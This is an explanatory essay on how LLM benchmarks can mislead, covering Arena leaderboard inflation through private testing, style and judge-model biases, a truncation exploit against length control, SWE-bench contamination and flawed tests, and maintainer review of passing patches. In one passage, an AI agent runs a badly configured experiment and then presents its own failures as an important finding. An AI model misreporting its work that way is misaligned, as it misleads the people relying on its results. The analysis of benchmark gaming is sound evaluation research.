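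A single rating also combines votes from different users and tasks. Suppose model A wins 90% of the votes against model B on programming prompts and 10% on poetry prompts. If 60% of prompts concern programming and the rest poetry, A wins 58% of all votes and leads by 56 Elo points. If the programming share falls to 40%, A trails by 56 points, although neither model has changed. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) criticizes such rankings for implicitly assuming that all users have the same preferences.

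The prompts on the Arena change over time. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report that the share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. This matters most for models that the Arena no longer shows, because their ratings are based on the old mix. The paper also describes a simulation with four models in which the tasks gradually shifted from one kind to another. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking of the others too. The paper found that the Arena had almost or entirely stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, while its official list of retired models had only 47 entries.

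### Publishing the best of several scores

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is mainly about private testing. Several of its authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena. They found that some companies tested many versions of an unreleased model under anonymous labels, then published the score of only one. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

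Picking the best of several scores inflates it even if all the versions are equally good. Each score contains some chance error, and the highest score probably belongs to a version that was lucky. Suppose every version has a true rating of 1200 and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points:

| Versions tested | Average of the highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1206 |
| 10 | 1215 |
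| 27 | 1220 |
| 50 | 1222 |

The Bradley-Terry calculation treats the published score as if it were the only one, so it doesn't correct for this.

Singh and colleagues tested the idea by entering the same model twice under different labels. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

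The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. The paper's simulations suggest a boost of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, according to its summary, but about 50 points from testing 20, according to its main text. LMArena replied that the spread of the simulated scores was arbitrary. It estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would disappear as new votes came in. A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical versions would score about 14 points too high.

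In practice the versions differ, so part of the gain is real. If the true ratings of ten versions have a standard deviation of 20 points and the chance error is still 10, the highest score will be about 34 points above the average version. About four-fifths of that lead is real, and fresh votes remove only the fifth that is luck. LMArena considers the real part a benefit of private testing, because testing helps companies find their best model. But "best" here means best at winning Arena votes, and a company with 27 attempts has more chances to learn what wins votes than a company with one.

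Companies also learn from the prompts and votes they receive. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. LMArena objected that the paper undercounted open models, and put their share at 40.9%. Adding the 8.9% that the paper lists separately for 41 fully open-source models brings its total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

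To estimate the value of Arena data, the paper trained three copies of a model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena conversations. Their win rates against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. MMLU scores fell slightly, which the paper interprets as a sign of overfitting to the Arena. But MMLU mostly tests knowledge, so it can't show whether the model also got better at conversations outside the Arena. LMArena objected that a model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't prove that the data would produce the same gain with human voters.

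LMArena also denied having a secret policy. It said it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024 and that any company could enter as many versions as the site had room for.

### Llama 4 Maverick and the effect of style

In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labeled the model experimental, but many users assumed it was the released version, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder (2025) describes the experimental model's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to voters. The released version ranked 32nd,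 according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

The Arena's operators already had a way to estimate how much style contributes to a rating. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that ran the site at the time, adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds that A wins = ξ_A − ξ_B + γ × (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B) + similar terms for headings, lists and bold text

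The software estimates γ from the votes along with the strengths. If longer answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, γ is positive, and a model no longer gets credit for the votes that its length alone would predict. Length turned out to matter most by far. Its coefficient was 0.249, and the largest of the other three was 0.031. These are some of the changes in rank:

| Model | Ordinary rank | Rank adjusted for style |
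|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

Arena later also adjusted its rankings for the number of emojis and the tone of the answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the win rate expected from a 100-point lead. With these adjustments, the experimental Maverick dropped in the ranking.

The adjustment can also remove too much. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that is longer because it explains its reasoning, which may also make it more accurate. Because the regression doesn't measure accuracy, it may attribute to length some of the votes that accuracy won. A randomized trial that showed voters the same content at different lengths would separate the two effects. Someone would still have to decide whether style should count. Clear headings make a long answer easier to use, so it isn't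 a mistake for a reader to vote for them.

### The Arena in 2026

Companies may still test several versions and receive the results privately. But since September 2025, a model tested before its release has carried a "preliminary" label until it has received enough votes after release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* also requires a company that offers a model on the site before its official release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. The label addresses lucky scores, and the written confirmation addresses substitutions like Maverick. Neither rule requires companies to publish the scores of versions they abandon, which was the first recommendation of Singh and colleagues.

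Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records many smaller corrections. Arena now gives less weight to contests between models that appear often and discards votes from users whose voting looks arbitrary. In 2026, the site began turning some ordinary chats into contests partway through. Votes in these contests favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. In May, Arena added terms for both effects to its formula.

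In June 2026, the site also began to rank agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, partly by what happens during the work. Evidence from users' behavior needs a scoring rule too. One measure originally recorded only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. A model that made no mistakes got no credit, so Arena changed the rule in September to count every reply it could assess.

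### Judge models

Human votes are too slow and expensive for developers comparing dozens of training runs. In July 2026, Arena itself introduced rankings by reward models based on millions of its users' votes, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). Other evaluators use a general-purpose model as the judge. Judges were used earlier to recognize correct answers that rigid matching rules had rejected, but here the judge has no reference answer and must choose the better of two answers.

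AlpacaEval, a widely used example, gives 805 instructions to the tested model and to a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares each pair of answers and gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports a rank correlation of 0.94 between this ranking and the Arena's across 38 models. This high correlation doesn't show that the judge is reliable on individual answers, because a judge can rank models well while often being wrong about single comparisons. Suppose people prefer model A's answer to B's on 70% of questions, and a judge agrees with them only 60% of the time, whichever answer they prefer. The judge then prefers A 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of the time, so with enough questions it still ranks A above B.

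For single comparisons, the results depend heavily on the judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested judges on JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons in which one answer is objectively correct. It measured agreement using kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If both verdicts are equally common, a kappa of 0.77 means about 89% agreement.

| Judges | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|
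| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.875 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.782 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.720 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.653 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 (average) | 0.467 |

These figures measure agreement with correct answers. They don't show how well the judges would predict which of two correct answers people like better.

Judges also have biases, the best known of which is position bias, a preference for whichever answer appears in a certain position. Randomizing the order, as AlpacaEval does, keeps position bias from favoring either model, but it pulls all the win rates toward 50%. If a judge picks the first answer regardless of content on 20% of questions, a model that should win 70% of the time wins 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 66%. Evaluators can instead run every comparison in both orders and count only consistent verdicts, which doubles the number of judgments. The best recent judges have less need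 for this, since *Reliability without Validity* reports an average position bias of 0.020 for the three Claude judges and 0.004 for Kimi K2.5. But *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that position bias varies widely among models that judge answers about images as well as text.

Evidence on length is also mixed. All 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* had a length bias below 0.011 on MT-Bench, which the paper describes as an order of magnitude smaller than the effects in 2023 studies. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its judges still preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. In its tests with padded and truncated answers, Claude and GPT-4o marked down the padding but still preferred complete answers to truncated ones, as a good judge should. Other judges simply favored length. In *MM-JudgeBias*, models were swayed more by a wordier answer with the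 same meaning than by a change of order. The studies used different judges and tests, so length bias may be nearly absent in one setting and large in another.

A judge may also favor text like its own. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same answers. Each row of the table shows the win rates one judge gave four models against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
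|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

Mistral Large gave itself a win rate 12.8 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo gave it. Favoritism doesn't explain the whole gap, because Mistral Large also scored the other three models 4 to 10 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did. All three judges ranked the models in the same order, but the win rates mean little unless the reader knows which judge produced them. *MM-JudgeBias* still found in 2026 that judges tended to favor their own answers, while *Judging the Judges* found that judges' preferences for model families varied and that judges did not always prefer their own family.

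### The length-controlled win rate

The original AlpacaEval was easy to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, it beat its own normal answers 64.3% of the time. They therefore fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers the model) = logistic( model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term )

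The logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), is the one in the Bradley-Terry formula. The model term measures how much the judge favors the tested model in general, and the instruction term accounts for differences in difficulty between instructions. The tanh function levels off, so an answer that is already much longer than the other gains little from further length. After fitting the regression, the program sets the length difference to zero and calculates what the win rate would have been.

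Suppose a judge prefers a model's answer with probability 0.60, or a log-odds of 0.41, and the length term contributes 0.50 to the log-odds. Without that term, the log-odds are −0.09 and the probability is 0.48, so the model narrowly loses.

| Model | Win rate when told to be concise / normally / when told to be detailed | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% / 50.0% / 64.3% | 41.9% / 50.0% / 51.6% |
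| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% / 18.3% / 24.6% | 23.0% / 23.7% / 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% / 15.7% / 24.4% | 18.2% / 25.3% / 30.3% |

After the correction for length, the model judge's correlation with the Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with only 38 models the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The Arena ranking was not adjusted for length at that point, so the correction brought the judge's rankings closer to those of voters who also favored long answers.

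The correction created a new way to cheat, which is to cut all of a model's bad answers down to a few characters so that the regression attributes the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the corrected win rate was 25.9%, against 3.7% without length control. Adding a penalty that keeps φ small reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

Even without cheating, the corrected win rate still depends somewhat on how long an answer the prompt asks for. Claude 2.1's corrected win rate varied by 12 points between the concise and detailed prompts. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved another model's from 23% to 29% just by asking for different lengths. The paper argues that many requests have no obvious right length, so the user should specify one and the test should check that the answer meets it.

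The regression can correct only for features that someone has measured. It could include a term for lists or for the judge's own model family, but not for factual errors that the judge overlooks, because the data don't record them. A correction fitted to existing models may also stop working once developers train for the corrected score.

### Disagreement among people

Evaluators check model judges against human graders, but human graders also disagree with each other. In grading political even-handedness, two model judges agreed with each other more often than human graders did. This doesn't show that the models judged better, since two models can share a bias.

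Different patterns of preference can also produce the same agreement rate. Suppose that on every question, 92% of competent readers prefer the same answer. Two randomly chosen readers then agree 0.92² + 0.08² = 85% of the time, and a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with a random reader 92% of the time. Suppose instead that readers are unanimous on 70% of the questions and evenly split on the other 30%. Two readers again agree 85% of the time, but no judge can agree with a random reader more often than that. A few votes per question are usually enough to find the better answer in the first case, while in the second case 30% of the questions have no better answer.

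Prompts that divide voters also limit the ratings. If voters always split evenly on 30% of prompts, a model that wins every vote on the rest still wins only 85% overall, which limits its rating lead to about 300 points.

Some disagreement among raters comes from carelessness, and using more expert or attentive raters reduces it. Chiang and colleagues report that Arena votes agreed well with experts' votes. Huang and colleagues found that changing the top model required removing 2.74% of the expert votes on MT-Bench, compared with 0.003% of the votes on the Arena. They suggest that expert raters and carefully written questions explain the difference. But MT-Bench compared only six models, so the gap between first and second place may have been larger.

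People's standards also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on models whose developers had not altered them. For 14 pairs of models that voters saw often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. This share also rose among votes from the same internet address, so the arrival of stricter voters can't fully explain the increase. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Comparisons were much more stable than judgments of whether an answer was good enough. Subtracting the monthly changes in other unaltered models' results removed most of the drift from one model's results.

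Comparisons can't settle which readers' preferences should count. One response is to publish separate ratings for different kinds of use, as Arena has done since November 2025 for eight occupational fields and for expert-level prompts. The expert category contains only 5.5% of prompts, so its ratings have standard errors about four times as large as those of the overall ratings over the same period.

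## What a coding benchmark score says about useful work

A computer can run code and check the result, so measuring programming ability seems to need neither voters nor judge models. The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software. After its release in August 2024, developers routinely reported scores on it when they launched new models. OpenAI, which had compiled it, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Running the same tests on the same code nearly always gives the same result, but passing them doesn't guarantee that the repair is good.

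### How a task is built and graded

Open-source projects keep their code in public repositories, usually on GitHub. A user who finds a fault files a report called an issue. A programmer then submits a proposed change to the code, called a pull request, often with new tests. If the project's maintainers approve the change, they merge it into the main version.

The original SWE-bench of 2023 turned resolved issues from 12 Python projects into tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task has two sets of tests:

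- tests that fail on the old code and pass once someone has fixed the issue
- tests that pass both before and after the fix, which check that the change hasn't broken anything else

The model gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, but it doesn't see the tests. It solves the task only if every test in both sets passes. The reference is the fix that the project merged, called the gold patch.

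Many of the original tasks were unfair or unclear, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewers per task, and kept 500. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the group uses only 484 of these because the other 16 are unreliable on its computers. Leaving them out could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and the real effect is probably far smaller. Epoch AI also cuts off network access and deletes the repository's history after the issue, because a model could otherwise look up the human solution.

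### Correct fixes that fail the tests

The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the tasks. It took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. Another team checked every flaw the engineers reported.

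| Finding | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a specific implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features that the issue doesn't describe | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| No serious fault found | 40.6% | 56 |

One task is to fix a program that draws diagrams of Python code but ignores some of the information in it. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. A model that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails with an import error. In another task, the original pull request fixed three faults in a mathematical function, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that fault and then failed the tests for the other two.

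The first three rows add up to 82 tasks, or 59.4% of those audited. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because unfair tasks are common among those a strong model keeps failing. But 82 tasks are 16.4% of all 500, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%, and a model at 80.9% would have almost no room to improve. The audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. o3 solved those consistently, so their tests can be passed, though some may be too easy.

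### Contamination

A model can pass an unfair test if it has already learned the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter in Django, a toolkit for building websites, although the issue didn't explicitly ask for it. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

This is a sign of contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. Contamination is hard to avoid here because the projects' code and release notes are public and many developers train their models on public code. To test for it, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the gold patch and tests for each task and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks. Claude quoted a comment from the changed code word for word, and Gemini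 described the substance of a task and its fix from the task's ID alone. For the strongest cases, OpenAI used a judge model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

The experiment shows that the models had memorized some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores. Suppose two models can each solve 70% of unfamiliar tasks and always solve the ones they have memorized. If the first has memorized 50 of the 500 tasks, it scores (50 + 0.7 × 450)/500, or 73%. If the second has memorized 150, it scores 79%. The models are equally good at new repairs, but their scores differ by 6 points, which is as much as the best score rose over those six months.

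Unfair tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but the two errors don't cancel out. Memorization helps most on tasks with unfair tests, so a model that has memorized those tasks can outscore a model that is better at programming but hasn't memorized them. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which its search had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the 731 public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Five engineers reviewed each one and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken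 tasks. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

The best model's score of 80.3% shows that models can pass some broken tasks. Some tasks are broken in the opposite way, with tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Another 24.7% have other main faults, and a model that failed all of those could score at most about 75%. The best model must therefore have passed some of them too, perhaps by guessing what the hidden tests required or by reproducing the original code from its training data.

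### Scaffolds and computing resources

To repair a repository, a model needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs it as an agent. In Epoch AI's scaffold, the model chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, then receives the result and a reminder of how many tokens it has left. This repeats until the model submits its work.

Epoch AI reported in 2025 that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The effects may be this large partly because small problems accumulate over a long task. If an awkward tool causes an unrecoverable error in 1% of an agent's actions, the agent has only a 67% chance (0.99⁴⁰) of getting through 40 actions without one.

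Even the interface through which the scaffold calls the model can affect the score. The developer MiniMax reported that scores on tau-bench, a test in which agents deal with simulated customers, differed by 23 points between its own interface and a widely used standard one. When Epoch AI improved its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, the models it retested scored significantly higher on SWE-bench Verified, although their weights had not changed.

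Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models and a leading product, such as Claude Code, to find out what the best systems can do. Neither choice isolates the effect of the weights, because a standard scaffold may suit one model better than another, and a scaffold tuned for each model may also be tuned to the benchmark.

Computing resources also affect the score, because an agent installs software and runs programs while it works. An agent with the right plan can still fail a task if it runs out of memory or time. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports that in Anthropic's internal experiments, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, differed by 6 points between the setups with the most and the fewest resources. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time.

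Terminal-Bench 4.0 sets its limits using Anthropic's method. Its developers ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then chose a level that didn't affect the scores. Every task now allows eight hours, and the strongest models rarely or never run out of time. The developers also fixed 19 tasks and removed 8, including two with public solutions and two that all the latest models solved every time. Under the benchmark's current version numbering, a change in the first number means running the models again, a change in the second means only regrading saved work, and a change in the third leaves old results valid.

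Generous limits are fair for testing what a model can eventually do, but the resulting score doesn't reflect the cost of running it. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its Terminal-Bench run, while Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. A customer who pays by the token might care more about that difference than about a few points of accuracy.

Even with the same scaffold and resources, scores vary by chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models and two scaffolds. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero, where rounding errors can still change what an agent does.

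### Passing tests and getting merged

Maintainers have to keep working with the code they accept, so they consider more than whether it passes the tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares their decisions with the benchmark's. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches from five models, covering 95 tasks, without knowing which patches came from AI. They either accepted each patch or requested changes.

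The maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches and accepted only 68%, although the projects had already merged all of them. METR treats this as a measure of how inconsistent such decisions are, and divides each model's merge rate by 0.68. If the maintainers would merge a model's patches on 27% of tasks, its adjusted rate is 40%.

After this adjustment, the models' merge rates averaged 24.2 points below their test scores. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

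METR's standard error of 2.7 points leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% human baseline. That figure comes from only 47 gold patches, so its standard error is about 7 points, and the true rate could plausibly be between 55% and 81%. At 55%, the average gap would still be about 16 points, so it is much more certain that a gap exists than how large it is. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the gold patches, which would make the baseline too high and the models look worse than they are.

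Some of the rejected patches broke the project's style rules or were needlessly long. Others didn't properly fix the issue, or damaged other code in ways the tests missed. The gap was similar when METR also counted as accepted any patches the maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, so near misses don't explain the result.

METR also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a person.

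| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by tests but ties for last by maintainers, who found its code quality much worse than that of the Anthropic models. The order in the last column is uncertain because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length, which makes these estimates unstable. METR is more confident in the overall difference between the columns. It found only weak evidence that merge rates were also improving more slowly than test scores.

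The maintainers also reviewed a few patches that had failed the tests. These covered 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of them. This result may differ from OpenAI's audit partly because OpenAI deliberately picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, while METR's patches came from a pilot and a later check. A patch that fails an unfair test can also be bad for other reasons. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could be as high as 18%.

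The study measures what a project would get from an unrevised first attempt, and METR doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might fix many of the style problems. Finding out how useful an agent is in practice would require comparing the total time needed to reach an acceptable patch with and without it, a comparison METR suggests for future work.

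FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tries to include the maintainers' standards in the score. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the benchmark checks each patch against hidden tests and a maintainer's written criteria, such as following the project's conventions. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026. In Anthropic's comparison the next month, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%.

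This is closer to what a project needs, but a list of criteria is only a prediction of what the maintainer would decide. One could test that prediction as METR did, by showing maintainers the same patches without the scores and comparing their verdicts with the scores. Epoch AI reviews benchmarks for quality and has so far rated FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info".

### Grading real work by hand

Much useful work, such as planning a study or designing a chart, has no tests to run. In October 2026, Epoch AI published results from testing six models on 11 tasks from its own work. The tasks covered five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research on data centers (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

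In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) score models by the share of criteria they meet on a list that Epoch AI would also apply to an employee's work. They report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, but stress that this doesn't mean AI can do 65% of the job, because the models may have met the easier criteria. An employee would have to redo one of the experiments Astra ran, because Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

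Epoch AI published another round in November, in which GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2 (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The two models were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

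A test of this kind is small. Suppose the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 11 tasks, the average gap then has a standard error of 6 points. A measured gap of 17 points would probably be real, but the true gap could be from about 5 to 29 points. The tasks also come from a single research organization, and human graders have their own biases.

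Epoch AI's choice of tasks also partly explains why no model met the standard on any of them. Before publishing the October results, it removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that task. If evaluators keep removing tasks once a model can do them, a model can become more useful without its score rising.

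### Construct validity

Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures something they can't observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies the idea to language models by dividing a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands for it, a metric and a claim about the result.

SWE-bench Verified is meant to measure skill at software engineering. Each task is to repair a fault in one of 12 Python projects, and the metric is the share of repairs that pass all the tests. A typical claim is that a model that scores 80% could handle 80% of such repairs for a real project.

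The inference from a coding benchmark score to useful work can fail at any step. If the benchmark is contaminated, a model can complete the task without the skill it is meant to test. If the tests are unfair, the score is a poor measure of success at the task. METR's results show that even when the tests work as intended, the score can overstate a model's ability to do useful work, because maintainers want more than code that passes tests.

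Psychologists also distinguish several kinds of evidence for validity. Content validity is how well a test covers the important parts of its subject. SWE-bench Verified covers only Python, and the human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, so it includes little of the work of designing a large system. Predictive validity is how well scores forecast later performance. In early 2025, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, at a time when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. Someone judging the models' usefulness from those scores would probably have predicted that AI would make the developers faster.

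To find out how common such weaknesses are, Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of the rest, and 29 experts made the final selection of 445 papers that introduced benchmarks. The experts found that:

- 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested
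- fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks
- 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching to score answers
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models
- 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark was valid

The percentages are approximate because experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference.

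Bean and colleagues recommend measuring side skills, such as following the answer format, separately, so that a formatting failure isn't mistaken for a lack of the skill being tested. They also warn against reusing human exams without checking what the questions leave out. The AIME, for example, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model that scores well on it may not do as well on problems with larger numbers.

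A benchmark can be valid for one claim and not for another. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics problems, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are less satisfied with its use as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

### Correlation among benchmarks

Two tests of the same ability should rank models in a similar order, which psychologists call convergent validity. Tests of different abilities should agree less, which they call discriminant validity. Discriminant validity is hard to check for language models because newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything. A mathematics test and a programming test may therefore rank models similarly even if they measure largely different abilities.

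The best defense of imperfect benchmarks is that a test that mostly reflects a general ability, one that helps with many kinds of work, can rank models usefully even when its scores can't be taken literally. Unfair tasks that no model can pass lower every score equally and leave the order unchanged. METR says its results are not a reason to stop comparing models on benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in its study, had the longest time horizon by both measures.

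The defense works much better for models that are far apart. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability and an independent part specific to that benchmark, which has a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between two benchmarks is then

correlation = variance of general ability / (variance of general ability + variance of specific part)

Across all models, general ability might have a standard deviation of 20 points, which gives a correlation of 400/425, or 0.94. Among the few best models, the standard deviation might be only 3 points, which lowers the correlation to 9/34, or 0.26. Benchmarks that reliably separate good models from bad ones may therefore be little help in choosing between the top two.

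Epoch AI's index has a version for each of several fields, and these versions sometimes rank the leading models differently. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the full index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. The two tied when Epoch AI tested them on its own work in October. Larger differences in index scores matched the results of that test better. Open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index by six to seven months, struggled even with well-defined tasks.

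High correlation between benchmarks can also come from shared faults. If several coding benchmarks take their tasks from public repositories, a model that has memorized a lot of public code will do well on all of them. If they all grade by running tests, none will penalize code that is hard to maintain. Checking for this requires an outside measure of the same models, such as maintainers' decisions. The rank correlation between the two time horizons in METR's table is about 0.46, but the table's five models are far too few to tell whether the true relationship is strong or absent.
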